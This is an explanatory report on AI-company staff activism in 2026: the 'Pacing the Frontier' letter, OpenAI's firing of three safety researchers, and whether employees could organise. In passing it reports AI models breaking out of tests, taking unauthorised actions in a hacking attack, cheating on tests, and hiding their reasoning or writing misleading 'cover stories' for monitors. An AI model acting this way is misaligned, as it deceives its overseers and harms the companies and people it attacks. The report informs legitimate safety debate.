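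An invented example shows how this changes what we can learn from the number of signatures. At a company with 100 employees, ten support a letter strongly enough to sign it against their employer's wishes, and another 30 agree with it but would not take that risk. If the company opposes the letter, only the first ten sign. If the company endorses it, the 30 sign too, perhaps along with ten who have no real opinion and want to please their managers. The letter then has 50 signatures, but only a fifth of them come from people who would have signed against the company's wishes.

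The larger number of signatures is a better measure of opinion, though a worse measure of courage. If 40 people agree with a letter but only ten sign it, an outsider who counts signatures would underestimate support by 30. If 50 sign, the outsider would overestimate it by ten.

We don't know when people signed or what they knew at the time. Those who signed before publication had no public endorsement to rely on, but some may have seen executives' names already on the petition or known that OpenAI was helping with the wording. The 267 anonymous signatures suggest that executives' approval did not remove every worry. Some of these signers may have feared their employer, while others may just have wanted to avoid attention online.

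About 22 per cent of the launch-day signatories worked at Google or Meta, neither of which endorsed the letter that day. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely", and Meta declined to comment. Swante Scholz signed by name as a Google employee and wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Signing at Google took more nerve than signing at Anthropic, though a Google vice-president, Anca Dragan, also signed.

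By Trask's figures, roughly nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign the letter, even though the risk was low and their own chief executive had signed it. Perhaps nobody asked them, or they were too busy, or they disagreed. We can't determine which from the list of signatories alone.

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were trying to persuade a government, and for that purpose agreement between staff and executives may be more useful than a willingness to defy an employer. Defiance matters most when the employer is the one who has to give way, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. On SB 1047, employees and several of their employers had given Gavin Newsom opposite advice. In 2026, researchers, executives and two of the leading companies gave the White House similar messages. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that so much agreement among bitter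 rivals was "a warning that we really ought to pay attention to".

Two commenters on Mowshowitz's article disagreed about whether this would work. One thought employee letters succeed when they pressure management, and compared this one to physicists' letters against nuclear weapons, which had little political influence. The other, who occasionally speaks to policymakers, replied in effect that politicians don't know which problems are important, so a public statement from credible people makes it politically safer for them to act. Neither offered evidence beyond experience and analogy. But the second commenter's account is more relevant here, since the signatories asked officials to begin preparations, a much smaller step than giving up a weapon.

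### Does pacing suit the companies that are ahead?

A limit on the speed of research could help whichever company is ahead when it takes effect, because rivals would have a harder time catching up. Expensive rules might also keep smaller companies out altogether. The suspicion that the letter serves leading companies is easier to understand given OpenAI's part in its wording.

Some employees signed despite reservations. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI in a few hands. He signed anyway because he expected a mechanism invented during a crisis to be worse.

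"Pacing the Frontier" came four days after Microsoft and many other companies published a defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI later signed that statement, while Anthropic published its own position. The two letters don't strictly conflict, because a country could allow open models and still limit the pace of the most advanced research. But a company might find it hard to give away a powerful model under rules meant to track who can do what with it.

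Rivals also have an innocent reason to ask a government for help: competitors who privately agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, whatever their motives. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, mentioned in her comment that antitrust law makes coordination harder. John Schulman of Thinking Machines still wanted companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

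OpenAI and Anthropic gave up nothing by endorsing the letter, because it placed no duty on them. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a bill with penalties, so its later support for a request without penalties is weak evidence that it would accept a limit on its own research. But a system that bound every frontier company equally would also restrict the leaders, which would have the most research to slow. Whether pacing would be self-serving depends on who set the limit and whether outsiders could check it.

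### China and the cost of slowing

Axios reported that American companies and policymakers fear losing their lead to China if the United States slows down alone, especially as open-weight models catch up. Axios also estimated that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, so even talk of a slowdown could be costly.

The signatories asked for an international effort because slowing down alone doesn't work. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, signed but insisted that the United States should keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance. Alex Zhao, another OpenAI researcher, thought coordination between American companies was feasible and saw an arms race with China as the much bigger danger. Michael Thiessen of Google thought China had shown it was willing to cooperate.

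Some experts whom Nolan consulted suggested an arrangement like nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits and can verify that the other is keeping to them. Verification is the hard part, because inspectors can count missile silos but may not be able to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or serving chatbot users. If they can't tell, each country has reason to suspect the other of cheating and to cheat first.

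The objection about China is therefore at least as much a reason to develop tools as a reason not to. It becomes a strong argument against pacing if the research fails or China refuses to take part, and the signatories could not rule out either.

### Was the letter too vague?

Nolan called the language careful and slightly vague. Lauren Deason, a machine learning engineer at Meta, wrote when she signed that the idea of pacing needed much more clarity. Tim Fist, another critic Mowshowitz discusses, pointed out that the signatories had not specified any interventions or offered conclusive evidence that would convince lawmakers. Mowshowitz agreed that these were missing but thought including them would have been a serious mistake.

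Of the possible tools, Fist suggested starting with more transparency, government staff who can monitor companies, and better enforcement of export controls on AI chips. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, have found that a model's internal calculations can be repeated exactly if a company reports enough information about them. An inspector could perhaps rerun a sample of the calculations and compare the results to check whether the company's chips had done the work it claimed.

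Such tools would have to apply inside the companies. The signatories described their request as building on work to monitor frontier model releases, which Mowshowitz read as a pitch to the White House. The Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting several new models. But delaying a model's release does not stop its developer from using it internally to build the next one. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could "slow access without slowing the frontier".

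Nate Soares of MIRI, by contrast, criticized the letter for understating the danger. He complained that a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean either models that break out of tests, as OpenAI's had, or machines that replace humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research "accelerates out of control". Still, he was glad the letter existed and appreciated its clear request for help.

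Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence but thought that far fewer people would have signed if the letter had used the word "stop". He was probably right, given that people like Moore and Hadfield signed. But the letter's request is so vague that nobody can say exactly what would count as granting it; either a single research grant or a treaty might qualify.

### What followed, and what the letter caused

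The letter's clearest results are the companies' statements of 28 July, because they were responses to it. OpenAI said publicly that the world might one day need to pace AI development, and staff and critics can now quote that back to the company. Altman's remarks are harder to attribute to the letter. He had said much the same in a podcast interview released that day. On 29 July he told reporters that he had discussed pacing with White House officials, but he did not say whether those talks came before the letter.

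Fortune (2026) linked later training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to growing concern about safety, of which the letter was one sign. The companies paused while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions, and these incidents better explain the pauses. Altman had already said that the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause training, and both companies reportedly kept working on more powerful models.

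In September, the lawmakers who sponsored three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to set up a pacing framework by mutual agreement, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They shared the letter's vocabulary, and may have borrowed it, but they opened with reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies. They also addressed the companies, while the letter's signatories had asked the federal government to lead.

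Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The essay's title echoes the letter's, and a public list of more than a thousand supporters may have made the proposal easier to defend. But Amodei had signed the letter himself, and his company had been arguing for a way to slow down since June, so he might have written the essay without the letter.

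In Congress, the FRONTIER Act owes little or nothing to the letter, since it grew out of an earlier discussion draft.

The White House gave the signatories less than they wanted. The Associated Press reported in late September that Donald Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. He then signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. A few days earlier, the United States and China had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. That is the closest step to the international effort described in the letter, but it came out of a summit between the two presidents that also dealt with trade, and discussing incidents is far less than having tools to pace research.

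| Date in 2026 | Event | Likely role of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic calls for the option to slow or pause | None; it came first |
| July | OpenAI pauses training after the Hugging Face attack | None; Altman blamed the attack |
| 28 July | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse pacing tools | Direct; both were responding to the letter |
| 3 September | State lawmakers ask companies for a pacing framework | Possible; they cited incidents |
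| 12 September | Amodei's essay and commitments on outside evaluators | Possible; Anthropic already held this position |
| Late September | US–China dialogue and voluntary White House accord | No known link |

The letter may also have changed what employees believed about one another. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, hoped that coordination would become possible once people at rival companies, and in both the United States and China, saw that others also wanted to slow down. After July, a worried researcher at OpenAI or Google could at least name hundreds of colleagues and competitors who wanted the option to slow down. Nobody has measured whether this made employees more willing to act.

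## What do OpenAI's firings of October 2026 show about the risk of speaking out?

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers believe they were punished for raising concerns and working with outside safety groups. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information it was referring to. But the case does suggest that employees whose work includes talking to outside evaluators can lose their jobs partly over how they do it, and may never see the reasons in writing.

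### How a leak investigation reached the safety team

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on keeping advanced models under human control. Before joining OpenAI, they and researchers from several rival companies had started a paper on why developers should keep a model's chain of thought readable. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

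Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI let METR's team work in its offices for six days, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. METR had hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help analyse the agents' logs.

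*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened next. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the article "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI was trying to find out who had leaked the story.

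Security staff suspected Korbak, Balesni and Wang of telling Greenblatt about the internal designs of OpenAI's models. They called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 pm and fired them.

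All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak and colleagues also say they had no motive to leak, because the article undermined their efforts to get rival companies to agree on limits. OpenAI's public statements accuse them of mishandling information but do not name them as The Information's source.

OpenAI had good reason to take a leak seriously. A rival could save a lot of work by learning how its models are built. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions that a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company had been arrested a few weeks earlier. Even Anthropic, which gave METR unusually broad access in October, told its staff not to share model architectures with the evaluators.

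### What each of the three says happened

Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, but didn't say which messages were the problem. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, he wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

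Korbak had talked to Greenblatt through both Signal and OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy evidence, including any that might have shown he disclosed nothing.

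In their letter, the three say that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for the METR investigation during the work. That makes it harder to believe that Korbak broke a clear rule, and leaves room for an honest disagreement about what he was allowed to say.

Balesni's contact with outsiders was mostly about commitments between companies. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal that companies not build models that reason at length without writing their steps down. Balesni posted it in a Slack channel with two dozen members, including Pachocki. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sharing it.

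Balesni says that when OpenAI fired him, it told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation of leaking. An email giving him permission to talk to Greenblatt would help his case considerably, but it would not prove that he had removed everything OpenAI considered secret.

Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her this access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier, but IT never did, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. By her account, she opened a sensitive one by mistake in September, told the executive within minutes, and shared the contents with nobody.

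An OpenAI spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes Wang's dismissal the hardest of the three to understand. Perhaps OpenAI thinks she did something improper with what she read. The three mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, but say that OpenAI never raised it with them. If the memo was the real reason for any of the dismissals, the people dismissed over it had no chance to respond.

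### What OpenAI has said

In its first statement, OpenAI said its investigation had "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Common Dreams reported. On 9 October it added that they had violated "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said in a post that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

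OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR. But it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the three fired employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that at least some of the alleged mishandling happened during that work.

None of these statements identifies a document, a recipient or a rule. An employer can have decent reasons to withhold such details from the public, since describing a leaked secret may reveal more of it, and former staff have some claim to privacy. But the researchers say they never received a written explanation even in private, and neither reason accounts for that. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns.

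Wiblin suspects the stated reasons were a pretext, because he finds them weak and because they differed for three people fired at the same hour. The timing is poor evidence of this, since a company that has investigated several people together will usually want to tell them all at once, before they can warn one another, and they may well have broken different rules. Wang's case is better evidence, because she says OpenAI fired her for something the company had said it had no problem with.

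### The letter's three recommendations

On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, support open discussion between its safety staff and outside researchers, and keep its promise to embed outside auditors, but they did not ask for their jobs back.

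The day before the letter became public, an unnamed OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' requests, and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Wang responded, "Let's see how that pans out." Agreeing committed OpenAI to little that was new at that point, because the researchers were largely asking it to continue what it had said it would do.

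#### Outside auditors

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI has not stopped working with METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards.

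Their access falls well short of the "employee-like" access that Sam Altman had promised in September. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms:

- METR will first examine misaligned behaviour in a single large training run, although it had proposed a broader survey.
- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months.
- Transluce has six weeks, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

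Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. By contrast, Anthropic's October deal with METR included office space, hardware and internal tools.

All three former employees consider the November terms a retreat from Altman's promise, but it is doubtful that the firings caused the retreat. Balesni recalls that in the week he left, auditors were already negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. The company had apparently begun to interpret Altman's promise narrowly before it could use the firings as an excuse.

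#### Models that people can monitor

The researchers wanted frontier companies to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, as long as safety depends on monitoring. OpenAI's research leaders agreed that this "requires an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI".

This position is weaker than it sounds, because a company can sincerely support an industry-wide commitment and still build a less readable model while it waits for its rivals to join. The researchers also wanted coordination, but in their wording they would have asked OpenAI to hold back from building such a model in the meantime.

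#### Rules for talking to outsiders

The letter's most practical request was for OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. The company does not appear to have published general rules on this. The closest equivalent is the set of terms for the new assessors, which Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes.

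OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo's team can ask to speak to more people. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The team cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say that it refused.

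For employees on the approved list, these rules are an improvement, because they know that they may talk. An engineer who is not on the list and suspects that a colleague faked a safety test is in a worse position. She cannot discuss it with Apollo in confidence, since OpenAI would find out that she had made contact before she had explained the problem. (US whistleblower law would probably not protect that conversation either.)

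### Inquiries by lawmakers and California's lawsuit

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said on the day of the first report that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". He was not a neutral observer, since he had recently proposed a pause in the development of advanced AI.

On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

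Full answers would settle much of the dispute, but the signatories could not force OpenAI to give them because their party was in the minority. That party takes control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and gains the power to issue subpoenas (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A committee could then demand the investigation file if its leaders consider the firings important enough.

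California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The case concerns the Hugging Face attack. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices, so a verdict would not decide whether OpenAI could lawfully dismiss the researchers.

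The lawsuit might still bring out relevant documents. Bonta blames the attack on an "internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and how OpenAI treated employees who objected would be evidence of that culture. None of these accounts mentions a lawsuit by the three researchers.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the document he shared with three outside researchers was harmless brainstorming, and he blames his dismissal on his security memo to the board.

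According to Mowshowitz, he also claims that sharing of this kind was normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues confirmed this. Korbak, Balesni and Wang likewise say they acted within "the working norms of the time". Both claims may be true even if the written rules forbade what they did. When staff routinely break a rule, managers can choose whom to punish for it, and they are more likely to choose an employee who has annoyed them.

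Aschenbrenner has an argument that the other three lack. He says OpenAI told him that without the memo it would only have warned him. If it did, and we have only his word for this, OpenAI fired him because of the memo, even if he had also broken a rule.

Aschenbrenner may have been dismissed for other reasons. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman five months earlier, and he had not signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. And if Izmailov had made no similar complaint, the memo can't explain both dismissals.

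In these cases, OpenAI dismissed people who worked on safety, and each time it cited information handling. Their job titles are weak evidence that OpenAI singled them out, because safety researchers probably talk to outside experts more than most engineers do. More of them would therefore break a rule against careless sharing, even if OpenAI enforced it fairly.

### How could anyone tell retaliation from enforcement?

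A dismissal is retaliation rather than ordinary enforcement if the company would have kept someone who handled information the same way but had not raised concerns. The most useful evidence would therefore be how OpenAI treated people who did the same things but had not argued with executives about safety.

Suppose a company finds that six employees broke a rule by using disappearing messages to talk to outsiders. If it fires all six, it is enforcing the rule, though perhaps harshly. If it fires only the three who had campaigned for outside oversight, the rule does not explain why they were fired and the other three were not. OpenAI questioned other people besides Korbak, Balesni and Wang, but nobody has said publicly how many there were, what they had done or whether they kept their jobs.

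| Evidence | What would point to retaliation | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | It was unclear, or managers had ignored earlier breaches | OpenAI calls its policies clear; the researchers say it was still writing some of them |
| The breach | OpenAI cannot identify one | No document or recipient named; the researchers deny sharing confidential information |
| Treatment of colleagues | Others did the same and kept their jobs | Nothing |
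| The stated reasons | They change, or don't match what the employee heard | Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email; it later said the access was not the problem |
| Messages between the decision-makers | They discuss the employee's safety complaints | Nothing |
| Chance to respond | The company withholds the allegations | The researchers say they got nothing in writing and never heard about the memo |

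If the researchers' account of the process is accurate, there is fairly good public evidence that OpenAI handled the dismissals badly. The evidence about its motive is much weaker. OpenAI might have panicked about a leak and fired the three on thin evidence, regardless of their views on safety. Managers might also have been quicker to suspect them because of their arguments over METR's access and model design. In that case, their advocacy would have contributed to their dismissal even though the leak investigation was genuine.

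OpenAI can decline to explain the firings outside court, but a court could demand the missing evidence. In a case under SB 53, OpenAI might have to prove that it would have dismissed the researchers anyway.

### Are the remaining staff afraid?

Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang's warning that anyone who does either "could be next, without being told why". Korbak and Wang are both in a dispute with OpenAI, and the colleagues who contact them are probably among the most worried. Their reports make it likely that some people are afraid, but give little indication of how many.

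No public data measures a chilling effect at OpenAI since October. The company could publish the number of concerns that staff raised through its anonymous hotline before and after the firings, but the comparison would be hard to interpret. A fall might mean that people were frightened or had fewer problems to report, while a rise might mean that people who used to call METR now considered the hotline safer. Repeated anonymous surveys by an outside body would be more informative, especially if they asked whether people had decided against raising a concern.

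The next staff letter may give a rough indication of whether the firings made employees afraid to speak out. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", most likely nearly all before the firings. If far fewer sign a similar request, or many more withhold their names, fear would be one plausible reason. The comparison would work only if OpenAI endorsed the new letter too.

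The firings are likely to discourage some employees from talking to outside researchers, even if every dismissal was justified. Staff don't know what the three did wrong, so the only sure way to avoid repeating it is to avoid outside researchers altogether. That would deprive evaluators of some useful help. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

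Leaks could also do harm by destroying the trust between colleagues that Joshua Achiam wanted to protect in 2024. Clear rules would help with both problems. OpenAI could tell all its staff in writing which outside groups they may talk to, about what, and through which apps, without reopening the three cases.

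## Could AI employees achieve more by organising than by signing letters?

AI employees could probably achieve more by organising than by signing letters, but only if researchers who are hard to replace are willing to stop work together. Executives can read a letter and carry on, but a strike would disrupt the company's work every day it lasted. US law protects employees who organise over their own working conditions, but the protection weakens as their demands move from jobs and staffing towards how fast the company develops AI. An agreement between staff at rival companies could also break antitrust law.

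### The organising that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and used his first post on X to accuse AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post had 140 million views within about a day, according to Alberto in *The Singularity Paradox*. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", Fortune reported. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but raced anyway because they expected no rival to be as responsible.

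The Irish Times describes encrypted chats and private dinners where staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed how to organise. Some urged their executives to pause development. Others joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It wants stronger safeguards and aims to help employees collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin asked people thinking of leaving to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the Coalition already supports interested employees and is looking for ways to do more. Neither account gives its membership or describes a campaign it has run, so it is too early to judge the Coalition by results.

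Other technology workers have done more than sign letters. In Deccan Herald's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, the law professor Kate Andrias recalls the 2018 campaign against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google employees circulated a letter, but they also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to plan protests. Google did not renew the contract. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's UK staff voted to unionise, partly because they objected to military uses of AI. Bansal (2026) reports in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* that more than 1,600 people at Meta signed a petition against the company's plan to train AI on data from their computers, and that workers in London began recruiting for a union. None of these campaigns was mainly about losing control of AI.

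### Fears about unreleased models

In late November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly no longer believed that their companies could safely release their newest internal models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

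Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Another proposal was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies, but Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face attack supports that view, since OpenAI had not released the models responsible. Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

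According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, Democratic congressman Greg Casar responded that Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees. But people who brief a journalist anonymously don't commit themselves to anything. Executives could not tell from the article how many staff, if any, would refuse to work on the next model.

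### Should a worried employee quit or stay?

Alexander uses the name SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", for the view that safety-minded employees should quit, whatever their role and whatever rival companies do, and then tell journalists and governments why. Alexander opposes this as a general rule.

The best argument for quitting is that people should not help build something that might kill everyone. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone who carries on needs a very good reason. Quitting can also persuade outsiders, because someone who gives up a well-paid job is harder to dismiss as a marketer than someone who signs a letter. Mowshowitz notes that Coxon has since pledged to donate his equity.

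His resignation did get attention. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, although it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues. Around the same time, Nate Soares went to Washington to meet one member of Congress, and about six came to ask him questions. Robert O'Callahan resigned from a Google team that was designing faster AI chips. According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left in protest in October.

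The best argument for staying is that the company will fill the job with someone less worried about safety. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) argues that plenty of talented engineers want to work at these companies, so losing a safety researcher won't slow them down. Someone who stays can influence decisions and can still resign later, preferably with colleagues and because the company has crossed a limit they announced in advance.

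Alexander's broader reason, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is his fear that SURA would weaken safety-minded companies while the others kept racing. He supports a global pause but doubts it will happen. Without one, he thinks much of humanity's chance of surviving depends on safety-minded companies staying ahead and using their lead to make AI safe.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that this plan amounts to racing. Every company that considers itself the good one has a reason to speed up, so a rule that looks sensible to each company makes the world more dangerous when all of them follow it. His objection applies most strongly to people who make models more capable, and less to a tester who might stop a dangerous release.

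Employees can also threaten to quit unless they get what they want, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Alexander recommends Psst, a nonprofit that provides legal help to technology workers, for advice on threatening to quit and on whistleblowing. He warns that companies check how often each employee opened a document that later leaked.

### Alexander's case for a union

Alexander argues that AI researchers have more bargaining power than café staff, who are easy to replace. He says good researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each, so if a dozen of the best threatened to leave, their company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it.

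This seems to contradict Halberstadt, who thinks companies can easily find replacements. Both views could be right, because a company that can replace one engineer within weeks may be unable to replace a whole team that knows how its models work. Employees therefore have a good reason to organise before resigning.

Employees could organise without an official union, because US law protects any employees who act together over working conditions. Alexander says two people are enough. They could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. An official union can make the company bargain with it, but it needs majority support and, in his view, has less freedom to campaign on wider issues.

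He argues that many safety demands are also workplace demands, including whistleblower protection, audits and enough staff for safety teams. AI that automates research would also take researchers' jobs, so colleagues who don't fear extinction might join a campaign about it.

Finally, staff at different companies could make agreements that their executives can't. Alexander imagines OpenAI ordering its researchers to build a "looped transformer", a model that does more of its reasoning internally and leaves less for people to read. Sam Altman tells them that if they don't, Anthropic will build one first. OpenAI's union asks Anthropic's union whether its members would strike if Anthropic tried to build one. If they would, both unions can refuse, and neither company has to fear that the other will get ahead.

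The problem he wants to solve is real. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company that slowed down first could lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

### Whom does US labour law protect?

Alexander is right that employees don't need a union to have rights under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. In 1962, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act protected seven non-union machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop in Baltimore.

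But the Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to do things such as hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees. Courts also exclude managers who shape company policy. A researcher who decides what five engineers work on and effectively decides their promotions would probably count as a supervisor, whatever her job title. If so, the company could fire her for joining a strike. This is a problem for Alexander's plan, because the people who are hardest to replace often lead teams.

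Whether the Act protects employees also depends on their reasons for acting. In 1978, the Supreme Court held that it protects employees who campaign outside the company, for example on new laws, but not for causes that have too little to do with their interests as employees. In 2004, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled against nursing home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had acted out of concern for the residents and not over their own working conditions.

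AI researchers who strike because a model endangers the public could lose for the same reason. They would have a better case if they complained that managers had given them three days to do two weeks of testing. The table shows how well the Act would probably protect different demands, based on these decisions.

| Demand | Connection with working conditions | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and severance pay before AI replaces researchers | Direct | Strong |
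| No punishment for raising concerns | Direct | Strong |
| More staff for an overworked safety team | Direct if the complaint is about workload | Fairly strong |
| Outside evaluators with the access of employees | Indirect | Doubtful |
| Publication of how the company divides its computing power | Indirect | Doubtful |
| No model whose reasoning people can't read | Little | Weak |

Employees' legal protection also depends on how they protest. The Board protects people who stop work altogether, but generally not people who refuse one task while doing the rest and collecting their pay. OpenAI could probably fire researchers who refused only to build the looped transformer. They would be safer on a full strike, provided it concerned their working conditions.

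Alexander says that companies may hire replacements during a strike and then fire the strikers. This is slightly too pessimistic, because if the strike is legally protected, strikers who are permanently replaced are still entitled to return when a suitable job opens up.

He also thinks legal protection matters little, because firing dozens of leading researchers would be a public relations disaster. That may be true for famous researchers, but a junior engineer might need legal protection. She would have six months to file a charge with the Board, and could then wait years for a final decision.

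### Could staff at rival companies agree to slow research?

OpenAI and Anthropic both feared antitrust trouble if they agreed with each other to slow down, according to two people cited by The Irish Times. A safety rationale might not protect them, since the Supreme Court in 1978 rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

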